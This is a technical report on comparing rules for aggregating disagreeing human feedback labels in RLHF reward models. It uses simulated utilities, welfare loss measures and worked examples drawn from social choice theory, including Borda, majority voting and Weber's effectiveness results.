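# Testing rules for combining diverse human feedback with simulated utilities

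## Conflicting labels, aggregation rules and welfare loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Developers show annotators responses that the model has written and ask which response is better or how good each one is. They use the answers, called labels, to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. Annotators often disagree, but the usual kind of reward model gives each response only one score. Fitting it therefore settles the disagreement, so the fitting procedure works as a voting rule even if nobody chose it as one.

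Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, offers many voting rules, which can pick different winners from the same votes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options A, B, C from best to worst, four rank them A, C, B, nine B, C, A, four C, A, B, and two C, B, A. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, and elects C. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, recounts, and elects A. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head, drops the narrowest majority if the results form a cycle, and elects B. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use this theory to choose their rule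 deliberately, which they expect to make systems fairer, improve feedback on matters of fact and win wider acceptance.

One way to compare rules is to simulate a population whose preferences are fully known, including how strongly each person holds them. The simulated people label some responses, and the researcher applies each rule to the labels and measures how much less welfare its choice produces than the best option would. Researchers have done this for elections since the 1970s and have recently started doing it for reward models. The results depend on the simulated population, and it is not obvious in advance how much.

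### How labels reach a reward model

Most labels are comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and rates them on a scale that might run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale of this sort and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, that does not allow ties. In that work Anthropic, like others, trained its reward model only on which response the annotator preferred and discarded how strongly they preferred it.

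The standard tool for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y a score r(y) and models the probability that an annotator prefers y to z as σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. An annotator should prefer a response that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Developers pool everyone's labels and find the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

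Some datasets hold ratings instead. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then fitted a reward model by squared error, which targets the average rating. Before fitting, they removed much of the disagreement. When the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, they recruited two more annotators, and they kept only the three sets of ratings that agreed most. They then dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining ratings were still too far apart, though they acknowledged that such gaps can come from individual preference as well as from misunderstanding the task. In total, filtering removed about half the annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses a similar procedure for comparisons, in which the final label is the rounded average of the three preference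 scores that agree most.

Such filtering makes sense if there is a right answer that a careful annotator would find. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each. Annotators diverged on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and categorized the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Response length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in a response contributed in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Annotators can also disagree without either having made a mistake, as with a prompt that asked whether a gold or a silver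 necklace makes the better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference.

The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the coders agreed only moderately. However, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), some labels record a weak preference that the task helped create, and some record no preference at all. A realistic population would therefore include both people who want different things and labels that are partly noise.

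### Utility, welfare and welfare loss

A simulation separates these two sources of disagreement. A utility is a number that measures how good a response is for one annotator, and the utility model is the probability distribution from which the researcher draws these numbers. The label model turns utilities into labels. In the simplest label model, an annotator always picks the response with the higher utility. In others, the annotator sometimes errs, more often when the two utilities are close.

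The welfare of a response is its average utility over the whole population. A rule selects a response using only the labels. Its welfare loss is the welfare of the best available response minus the welfare of the response it selects, and its expected welfare loss is the average of this loss over many simulated populations.

An example with five people and three colours is enough to distinguish most of the rules. In one from Maura-Rivero and colleagues' *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Plurality selects the response that most people rank first, which is blue. Pairwise majority, also known as Copeland's rule, compares the responses two at a time and selects the one that wins the most comparisons. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it wins again.

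The Borda score of a response is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. All five people put red above green and two put red above blue, so red wins 7 of its 10 individual comparisons, against 6 for blue and 2 for green. Borda therefore selects red, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. If green is removed, Borda selects blue. With only two responses, the Borda score is the share of people who prefer the response, so Borda, plurality and pairwise majority all select the same response.

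A maximal lottery selects a response at random, with probabilities such that no other choice, random or not, beats it in expected majority margin. The margin of one response over another is the share of people who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. If one response beats all the rest head to head, as blue does, the lottery picks it with certainty. Otherwise it randomizes among several responses. Among the 23 voters above, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. The lottery favors B, whose one defeat is the narrowest, and picks it with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11.

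Score averaging selects the response with the highest mean rating. Raw ratings equal the annotators' utilities. With rescaled ratings, each annotator stretches their ratings to fill the scale, so that the worst response gets the lowest mark and the best gets the highest. To capture disagreement, a distributional reward model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for instance, uses a mean and a standard deviation.

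The information so far doesn't determine which colour is better for the five people. Suppose the two who rank red first have utilities of 1 for red, 0.5 for green and 0 for blue. The other three might be lukewarm about blue, with utilities of 0.6 for blue, 0.45 for red and 0.4 for green. Red then has a welfare of 0.67 and blue has 0.36. If the three are instead keen on blue, with utilities of 1 for blue, 0.1 for red and 0 for green, blue has a welfare of 0.6 and red has 0.46. The rankings are the same in both cases, so people who label without error give the same comparison labels.

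| Rule | Choice if lukewarm | Welfare loss | Choice if keen | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, pairwise majority, maximal lottery | blue | 0.31 | blue | 0 |
| Borda | red | 0 | red | 0.14 |
| Score averaging, raw | red | 0 | blue | 0 |
| Score averaging, rescaled | blue | 0.31 | blue | 0 |

Rescaling fails in the lukewarm case because it stretches a mild preference to the full scale. Raw averaging never fails, but only because its ratings are the utilities by assumption, and nobody has such ratings from real annotators.

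Some studies report the loss in relative terms, as efficiency or distortion. Efficiency is a rule's gain over a random choice divided by the largest possible gain. In the keen case, a random colour yields 0.42 on average, red yields 0.46 and blue yields 0.6, so choosing red achieves 0.04 of a possible gain of 0.18, or 22%. Distortion is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare the rule achieves, which is about 1.3 in the same case. Theorists usually report its highest value over all the populations they allow.

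### Why a Bradley-Terry fit ranks by Borda score

Under ideal conditions, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses exactly as Borda does. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives the theorem and a short proof. The theorem applies to a fixed prompt and assumes that the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from one distribution D. It also assumes that there are enough labels to determine P(y ≻ z), the share of annotators who prefer y to z, for every pair, and that the model can give each response any score, whatever scores the others have. If the fit has a finite best solution r, then one response has a higher score under r than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

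The fit minimises the expected loss

L(r) = −E[ P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) ],

where the average runs over y and z from D. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. A given response y enters the loss as the first member of some pairs and the second member of others. Since P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) add up to 1, the two contributions combine into

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · E_z[ σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z) ] = 0.

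D(y) is positive for every response that can come up, so the average after it must be zero, which gives

E_z[ σ(r(y) − r(z)) ] = E_z[ P(y ≻ z) ] = Borda(y).

The left side is the model's predicted average win rate for y, and the right side is the actual one. Let f(t) = E_z[ σ(t − r(z)) ]. This function is the same for every response, and it increases with t because σ does. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), r ranks the responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

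The equality between predicted and actual win rates goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments; Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the ranking result for RLHF in 2024. In the colour example, if every pair is equally common, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. It matches each colour's average win rate, as the proof requires, but reverses the majority preference between the top two.

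As Halpern and colleagues put it, Borda favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support, which suits people who want compromise but not those who mind blandness. Later training can magnify this effect. In the idealised optimum, the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr(y)), so with a large β even a small gap in score moves a lot of probability. The ranking also depends on D, so a pool that happens to contain many paraphrases of one answer can change the Borda scores of all the other answers even if nobody's preferences change. Real reward models are also restricted, because they have far fewer labels than possible pairs and a single set of parameters ties the scores of different responses together.

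### Majority labels and other losses

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting and discard the minority labels, which changes the voting rule. Every P(y ≻ z) becomes 1 or 0, so the right side of the last equation becomes the share of contests that y wins by majority. When all pairs are equally common, ranking responses by this share is Copeland's rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show that a reward model fitted in this way ranks first any response that beats every other by majority. With the five people above, the model ranks blue first, although the loss has no finite minimum and blue's score grows without limit.

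Xiao and colleagues add that each pair usually gets only one label in practice, so every comparison in the data is already 1 or 0. They conclude that ordinary RLHF follows the majority without modification. This is true of the dataset but not necessarily of the annotators, because the majority on each pair is one person's label. An annotator drawn at random from the five would label red above blue 40% of the time. A reward model that learns from many similar pairs is therefore trained on that mixture of labels, under the conditions that lead to Borda.

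Majority labels have drawbacks that a voting analysis does not show. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier annotation research in which majority voting under-represented some sociodemographic groups. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels and found that the models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Training on all the individual labels did not fix this.

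Changing the training loss is another way to change the rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents one loss designed to imitate Copeland's rule and another designed to imitate Kemeny's, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. For a label that ranks y above z, the Kemeny loss is σ(−(r(y) − r(z))/τ). As τ shrinks towards zero, this becomes 0 if the scores agree with the label and 1 if they do not, so the total loss counts the contradicted labels. An and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores then approach a Kemeny ranking, provided the model can represent one.

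Their result for Copeland is weaker. They show that for any single pair, the best score difference has the same sign as the majority preference, and that a smoothed count of wins approaches an exact count when the scores are held fixed. Neither fact guarantees that the best scores over many responses follow Copeland's ranking. The support for this claim comes from synthetic tests with five, seven or nine options, in which the Copeland loss found the Copeland winner where majorities were stable but became unreliable near ties. The Bradley-Terry loss missed that winner in the cyclic and near-tie populations. The tests measure how closely each loss follows a voting rule and do not measure welfare.

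### What average utility takes for granted

Averaging utilities makes sense only if a utility of 0.6 means as much for one annotator as for another. Rankings don't provide this information, and ratings provide it only if people use the scale in the same way. In a simulation, the utilities are comparable by assumption, because the researcher assigns them all on one scale.

The best-known argument for maximising average utility comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1953 he considered an impartial observer who must choose between societies without knowing whose place she will take, and who gives every place the same probability. He argued that if she chooses rationally in the sense of expected utility theory, she will pick the society with the highest average utility. In 1955 he proved that if each individual and society as a whole obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent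 whenever every individual is, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so weighting everyone equally still requires a common scale for their utilities. Amartya Sen later objected that numbers describing how a person chooses between gambles need not measure how well off that person is.

Average utility also doesn't depend on how utility is distributed among people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the annotators 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, is higher for the even response (4 rather than 3 with two people). An advantage of Nash welfare is that doubling one person's utilities doubles every product and so leaves rankings unchanged, though it does need a meaningful zero. The choice of criterion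 can change whether a rule appears to perform well. Under Nash welfare, red is the better colour even when the blue supporters are keen, because blue gives two people zero utility, so Borda's loss in the table disappears. Ordinary labels give little information about such a criterion, because a single comparison from each annotator cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that splits evenly into two camps with strong opposite views.

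### Axioms

Rules can also be judged without utilities, by listing conditions that any acceptable rule should meet and checking which rules meet them. Unanimity, or Pareto optimality, requires a rule to rank y above z if every annotator does. Condorcet consistency requires it to pick a response that beats every other by majority, if there is one. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of such conditions unless it copies one person's ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to reward models whose score is a linear function of fixed features of the response. An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit respects unanimity, but a linear one can violate it because one set of weights has to serve every comparison. Fitting to majority preferences does not fix this,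 though Ge and colleagues construct another rule that does. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss also works. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, treat axioms and distortion as complementary, and warn that neither carries over unchanged from elections, since a reward model must score responses that no annotator has seen. Axioms also take no account of how much is at stake. Borda fails Condorcet consistency on the five people's rankings whether the blue supporters are keen or lukewarm, but in the lukewarm case its choice has the higher welfare.

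## How a simulated comparison works, with a worked example

A simulation can take the stakes into account because the researcher invents them. For n annotators and m responses, the procedure is:

1. Draw a utility u_i(y) for every annotator i and response y. The welfare of y is W(y) = (1/n) Σ_i u_i(y). This step requires a utility model.
2. Generate labels from the utilities. Choose between comparisons and ratings, and decide how often annotators err and how many labels each one gives.
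3. Sample the pairs that annotators label. Choose how often each pair comes up and how many labels to collect.
4. Apply every rule f to the same labels. Choose the rules and a way to break ties.
5. Use the hidden utilities to compute each rule's welfare loss, L_f = max_y W(y) − W(y_f), where y_f is the response that f selects. Choose whose utilities count and whether to state the loss in absolute or relative terms.
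6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 R times and report the average difference in loss between rules, with a confidence interval. Choose R.

A program usually runs step 3 before step 2, so that it generates only the labels it needs.

Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, used this kind of procedure for elections with 100 voters and 20 options. They drew utilities from uniform, exponential, Pareto and other distributions, and also from a spatial model in which voters value an option less the further away it is. They derived each voter's ranking from these utilities, broke ties at random and scored each rule on 20,000 simulated elections. None of the standard rules they tested came close to the best in every combination of utility model and welfare criterion.

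Part of this result follows from mathematics alone. Suppose voters are independent and the utility distribution treats all options alike. A voter's ranking then tells us only an option's place, so the best estimate of the voter's utility for the option in kth place is the expected value of their kth-highest utility. Adding these estimates across voters and choosing the option with the highest total gives the highest expected average utility of any rule that uses only rankings, a result that goes back to Boutilier and colleagues in 2015. With three options and utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected values are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. These are equally spaced, so a researcher who chooses independent uniform utilities has made Borda the best rule before running the simulation. With exponential utilities of mean 1, the expected values are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33, and the best rule gives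 more weight to first places than Borda does.

The utilities can also come from data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees as utilities, simulated one comparison per respondent for training, and measured welfare on the ratings of held-out respondents.

### Three utility models behind the same rankings

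This example and its numbers were invented for this report. Of 100 annotators, 55 rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst and 45 rank them B, C, A. They label all pairs equally often and never err. Pairwise majority picks A, which beats both B and C by 55 to 45. Borda picks B. All 100 annotators prefer B to C and 45 prefer it to A, so its Borda score, the average of these two shares, is 0.725, against 0.55 for A and 0.225 for C. A Bradley-Terry fit follows the Borda rule under the ideal conditions that Halpern and colleagues set out. Both rules use only the rankings, so they make the same choices for any utilities consistent with those rankings.

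At least three quite different utility models fit these rankings. The table gives utilities and welfare in the order A, B, C.

| | Utilities of the 55 | Utilities of the 45 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 | 0, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.385, 0.735, 0.280 |
| Model 2 | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 | 0.640, 0.190, 0.113 |
| Model 3 | 0.2, 0.02, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.110, 0.461, 0.225 |

In model 1, the majority likes B almost as much as A, while the minority gets nothing from A. In model 2, the majority strongly prefers A, and the minority barely cares which response it gets. In model 3, the choice matters little to the majority and a lot to the minority. The best response is B in models 1 and 3 and A in model 2, which gives the following losses.

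| Rule | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | 0.35 | 0 | 0.351 | 0.234 | 0.140 |
| Borda | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Score averaging, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 0.351 | 0.117 | 0.070 |
| Score averaging, raw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights on the three models, Borda beats majority. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, majority beats Borda. If models 1 and 3 split the remaining weight equally, the order switches when model 2's weight is about 0.44. The comparison labels provide no basis for choosing the weights, since all three models produce the same labels.

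Rescaled ratings carry some information about strength of preference, and they give the right answer in models 1 and 2. But in both model 2 and model 3, rescaling produces (1, 0.1, 0) for the 55 and (0, 1, 0.5) for the 45, so any rule that uses only rescaled ratings must make the same choice in both. Choosing A loses 0.351 in model 3, and choosing B loses 0.45 in model 2.

Raw score averaging has no losses because, as with the colours, its ratings are the utilities by assumption. This is therefore not evidence that developers should collect ratings, and losses can appear if people use the scale differently. Suppose the 45 annotators in model 3 use only the bottom fifth of the scale and rate the responses 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean ratings are then 0.11 for A and 0.101 for B, so raw averaging picks A, with the same loss of 0.351 as majority. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical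 methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) lists among the common pitfalls a failure to separate the information available to the simulator from the information available to the estimator. Raw averaging is still useful for checking the code, because any loss when ratings equal utilities must come from a bug.

### Labels with errors and unequal pairs

The losses for majority and Borda are calculated for annotators who never err. A noisy annotator instead prefers y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where a higher β makes the labels more reliable. At β = 5, this annotator picks the better response 62% of the time if the utilities differ by 0.1 and 92% of the time if they differ by 0.5. With enough of these noisy labels, majority and Borda both pick the best response in all three models, so every loss in their two rows falls to zero.

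This happens because annotators make more errors when their preference is weak, so the errors carry information about strength of preference. In model 1 the 55 annotators who prefer A barely distinguish it from B and choose it only 62% of the time, while the others choose B 99% of the time. A therefore gets 35% of the labels instead of the 55% it would get without errors, and majority picks B. As β rises, the labels become more reliable and carry less of this information. At β = 15 majority fails in model 3 again, and above about 23 all the losses in the table return.

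Errors don't reveal average utility in general either. Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain why in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* Let L be the difference in utility between two options for a randomly drawn user. If each user gives one label, the pooled labels reveal the average of σ(βL), but the ranking by welfare depends on the average of L. Because σ is nonlinear, the two averages can favour different options. Adding more users doesn't fix this, but repeated labels from the same user on the same task do help. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number needed per user and task grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. Simply averaging each user's estimated utility differences, after limiting them to the possible range, needs far more labels, on the order of 1/Δ². Such repetition is rare in practice. They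 cite a dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users of LM Arena, a site where visitors compare language models' answers.

The choice of pairs can also reverse a result. Suppose the labels are again error-free and the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from one pool. Borda picks B only because B beats C by such a wide margin. If C makes up less than a tenth of the pool, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first, and Borda then has the same losses as majority. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang find that the worst-case welfare ratio of RLHF has no upper limit if the pairs do not come from independent draws.

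The number of labels matters too. Brodkey and colleagues compare uniformly random pairs of responses with pairs in which the current policy supplies one of the two. For a given accuracy, their bound on the number of comparisons grows with m(m − 1)/2 for random pairs and with m − 1 for pairs that use the policy, where m is the number of responses. With 20 responses, these factors are 190 and 19. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that one sampling method gave better rankings than random pairs when labels were practically unlimited, but a different method did best when labels were scarce. A simulation with unlimited labels can therefore favour a method that would do badly with the number of labels a developer can collect.

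### Four ways to measure the loss

Absolute loss is one measure of how badly a rule did. For the three failures of majority and Borda, the table adds efficiency and the ratio of best to achieved welfare, which is the ratio used in distortion.

| Failure | Absolute loss | Efficiency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority in model 1 | 0.35 | −30% | 1.91 |
| Borda in model 2 | 0.45 | −38% | 3.37 |
| Majority in model 3 | 0.351 | −79% | 4.19 |

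Borda has the worst failure by absolute loss, but majority's failure in model 3 is the worst by the other two measures. Someone who wants to avoid the worst case would therefore choose majority if they measure by absolute loss and Borda if they use either of the other measures.

Absolute loss gives more weight to populations with more at stake. This is reasonable if the utilities really are on one scale, but if the researcher chose each utility model's scale arbitrarily, the weights are arbitrary too.

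Efficiency removes the scale. All three values are negative, so a random response would have done better on average. Majority looks especially bad in model 3 because even the best response is only 0.196 better than a random one. But efficiency depends on which other responses are available. Adding seven responses that are worth nothing to anyone raises majority's efficiency in model 1 from −30% to 41%, although majority still picks A and still loses 0.35. The order of averaging also matters. With equal weights, the mean of majority's three efficiencies is −3%, but its total gain over random choice divided by the total possible gain is 11%. Armstrong and Mattei use the second average and call it "normalized gain".

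The ratio also removes the scale, but it depends on where zero lies, because it grows large when a rule's choice has a utility close to zero, as A does in model 3. If every utility were higher by 1, the ratio would be 1.32 for majority in model 3 and 1.38 for Borda in model 2, so Borda's failure would again be the worse one. Adding the same amount to everyone's utilities changes neither absolute loss nor efficiency. For the coffee data, Brodkey and colleagues report that the group with the highest ratio averaged 1.08 under their method, which can treat groups differently, and 1.28 under a method that gives everyone the same lottery.

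A researcher can also count how often a rule picks the best response. With equal weights, majority does so a third of the time and Borda two thirds, so Borda does better, as it does on average loss. But this count doesn't measure how large the failures are. If model 2 has a weight of 0.46 and the others 0.27 each, Borda picks the best response 54% of the time, yet its average loss is 0.207, higher than majority's 0.189. Aiyer and Shao use a stricter count, in which anything short of the exact welfare ranking is an error. Borda then fails in model 3 even though it picks the best response, because it ranks A above C and C has the higher welfare. Majority gets the full ranking right only in model 2 and Borda only in model 1, so they tie when the weights are equal.

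### Paired differences and confidence intervals

Every rule works from the same labels, so it is natural to report the difference in loss within each repetition, D_r = L_majority,r − L_Borda,r. If these differences have mean D̄ and standard deviation s over R repetitions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is D̄ ± 1.96 · s/√R. If each repetition draws one of the three models with equal probability, the expected difference is 0.084 and the standard deviation is 0.377. If the sample mean and standard deviation matched these values exactly, 100 repetitions would give an interval from 0.010 to 0.158, and 10,000 would give 0.076 to 0.091.

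*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same method for comparing language models on a shared set of questions. The variance of a difference is

Var(L₁ − L₂) = Var(L₁) + Var(L₂) − 2 Cov(L₁, L₂),

so pairing makes the interval narrower if the two losses tend to rise and fall together. They usually do, because many populations are hard for every rule and because rules often agree on the winner. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 percentage points to reach significance, a paired one needs 8, and a paired one that also averages several answers per problem needs 2 to 4. A simulation allows a similar gain, since generating several sets of labels for each population averages out the label errors. That leaves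 the variation between populations, which only more populations can reduce.

The three-model example is an exception. Exactly one of the two rules fails in every repetition, so the losses move in opposite directions and their covariance is negative. The unpaired formula would give a standard deviation of 0.269 instead of 0.377, making the interval too narrow. The paired formula is correct whether the covariance is positive or negative, which is a better reason to use it than the possibility of a narrower interval.

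Morris and colleagues advise choosing the number of repetitions, R, based on the precision the comparison needs. For a standard error of 0.005, the example needs about 5,700 repetitions. Of 100 articles with simulations that they sampled from a medical statistics journal, 87 stated the number of repetitions, but only 4 of those justified it, and 93 of the 100 did not mention the uncertainty that comes from a finite number of repetitions.

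All of these intervals assume that the utility model is correct. If the weights were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the interval from 10,000 repetitions would run from about −0.138 to −0.122. This interval excludes zero as clearly as the one for equal weights, but its values are negative instead of positive.

### Guidance from simulated elections

Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, reviewed 163 papers from three AI conferences. Among those that used rankings, 55% generated at least some of their data from the "impartial culture", in which every ranking is equally likely, and 16% used nothing else. They consider it highly unrealistic but accept it as a common standard of comparison if researchers also use other sources. They suggest real elections, spatial models with several dimensions, the Mallows model, in which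 votes scatter around one central ranking, and urn models, in which each vote drawn makes identical votes more likely. They also warn that keeping the usual Mallows parameter fixed while adding candidates changes the character of the elections, so results for different numbers of candidates can't be compared without a correction.

This is good advice, but it mostly concerns rankings. All three models in the example have the same rankings, so a researcher could vary the source of the votes as widely as Boehmer and colleagues recommend and still miss the reversal between Borda and majority. A study of welfare also has to vary the utilities behind each set of rankings.

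Morris and colleagues recommend varying several factors together where possible, because one factor can change the effect of another. In the example, which rule is better depends on the utility model when labels are free of error, but not at β = 5. Morris and colleagues also ask whether the way the data are generated favours one of the methods. The same question applies to the welfare measure. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) reports its design especially well, listing every rule, source of votes, welfare measure and type of voter behaviour, with 10,000 simulated elections per setting. One of its three measures is Borda welfare, which values an option by its positions in the voters' rankings. If voters are honest, the Borda rule maximises that measure by definition, much as raw averaging maximises average utility.

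*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose a rule without assumptions about how the data arise. The method splits the evaluators at random into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both, and chooses the rule whose two results agree most on average. For the 100 annotators in the example, the two groups would agree about 97% of the time under Borda and about 63% under majority, because a 55 to 45 lead often disappears in one of the groups. The method would therefore choose Borda in all three models, including model 2, where B has less than a third of A's welfare.

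## Independent random utilities in Weber's comparison of voting systems

Agreement between groups of evaluators does not measure welfare, so a study of welfare has to assume a utility model. The simplest model draws each voter's utility for each option independently at random. Weber (1978) used it to compare voting rules by the welfare they deliver in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, a discussion paper from Yale's Cowles Foundation. The model is unrealistic, but most of its results have exact formulas, which make it easy to see what each result depends on.

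### Weber's model and measure

Each of n voters draws a utility for each of m options, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An option's total utility then has mean n/2 and variance n/12 and is nearly normal when n is large. The best option has an expected total of about

n/2 + √(n/12) · N(m),

where N(m) is the expected maximum of m independent standard normal variables, which is 0.56 for two options and 1.54 for ten. A random pick has an expected total of n/2. Weber defines the effectiveness of a rule as the limit, as n grows, of

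(E[total of the winner] − n/2) / (E[total of the best option] − n/2).

This is efficiency in a very large electorate, with the averaging done before the division.

The GitHub user endolith transcribed Weber's formulas and tables in *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"* because no searchable copy was online. With m options, plurality has an effectiveness of √(3m)/(m + 1) and Borda has √(m/(m + 1)). Weber also considers a ballot on which each voter votes for half of the options.

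| Options | Plurality | Vote for half | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.65% | 81.65% | 81.65% |
| 3 | 75.00% | 75.00% | 86.60% |
| 5 | 64.55% | 79.06% | 91.29% |
| 10 | 49.79% | 82.99% | 95.35% |
| Limit for many options | 0% | 86.60% | 100% |

Each of these figures is the correlation between the points a voter gives the options and the voter's utilities for them, both measured from the voter's own average. With many voters, total points and total utilities are jointly normal with the same correlation, so the option with the most points captures that fraction of the possible gain. A plurality ballot gives one point to the favourite and none to the others, so with ten options it does not distinguish between nine of them. Borda points rise in equal steps from one rank to the next, as do expected utilities when they are drawn from a uniform distribution and ranked.

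A voting rule that uses some information about strength of preference can do better than Borda. Under approval voting, Weber's voters approve every option they value above their average for all the options. With three options, a voter approves the middle one if its value is closer to the top option's than to the bottom option's, which a ranking does not show. Approval's effectiveness is then 87.5%, compared with 86.6% for Borda.

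Effectiveness does not measure how much welfare is at stake. With 100 voters and ten options, the best option has an average utility of about 0.544, Borda's choice 0.542, plurality's 0.522 and a random pick 0.5. Using plurality therefore loses half of the possible gain over a random pick, but only about 4% of the best option's average utility. With 10,000 voters, these differences are ten times smaller, because every option's average utility approaches 0.5.

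### Two responses

With two options, every rule in the table scores 81.65%, because each then amounts to a majority vote.

The figure itself comes from the utilities. Let D be a voter's utility for one response minus their utility for the other, and assume that D is symmetric about zero. Let T be the sum of D over all voters, and let V be the number of voters who prefer the first response minus the number who prefer the second. The better response beats a random pick by |T|/2 on total utility. The majority's choice beats it by T · sign(V)/2, which is negative when the majority is wrong. For large n, T and V are jointly normal with mean zero, and their correlation is

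ρ = E[D · sign(D)] / √E[D²] = E|D| / √E[D²].

For two such variables, E[T · sign(V)] = ρ · E|T|, so the effectiveness is ρ, which equals the mean absolute utility difference divided by the standard deviation of the difference. With uniform utilities, the mean absolute difference is 1/3 and the standard deviation is √(1/6), so the effectiveness is √(2/3), or 81.65%.

The effectiveness varies with the distribution of D. If D is normal, it is √(2/π), or 79.8%. If 90% of voters have a difference of size 0.1 and 10% have one of size 1, it is 0.19/√0.109, or 57.5%. If every difference has the same size, it is 100%. The effectiveness therefore measures how unequal the stakes are among voters. It is the same for any ordinal rule (one that uses only the order of preference).

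No other ordinal rule could do better here. In *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023) prove that with two options, majority maximises expected welfare whenever all utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. Majority still falls short of 100% because the labels do not record how strong each preference is.

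This matters for human feedback because preference datasets often have only two responses per prompt. A simulation that draws two responses per prompt and treats each prompt separately cannot show whether Borda or majority performs better, because the two rules give the same result under any utility model. They can differ only if something connects the pairs, such as a third response to the same prompt or a reward model that shares its parameters across prompts.

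A two-response simulation can still compare types of label. Suppose utilities are uniform and annotators call a preference strong when the utilities differ by more than 0.4, which happens 36% of the time. Counting each strong label about 3.3 times as much as a slight one raises effectiveness from 82% to 95%. In the population with differences of 0.1 and 1, counting strong labels ten times as much raises it from 57.5% to 100% for any threshold between those values. These gains require all annotators to mean the same thing by "strong". Even so, they suggest that developers may lose more by discarding strength ratings than they could recover by choosing a better ordinal rule.

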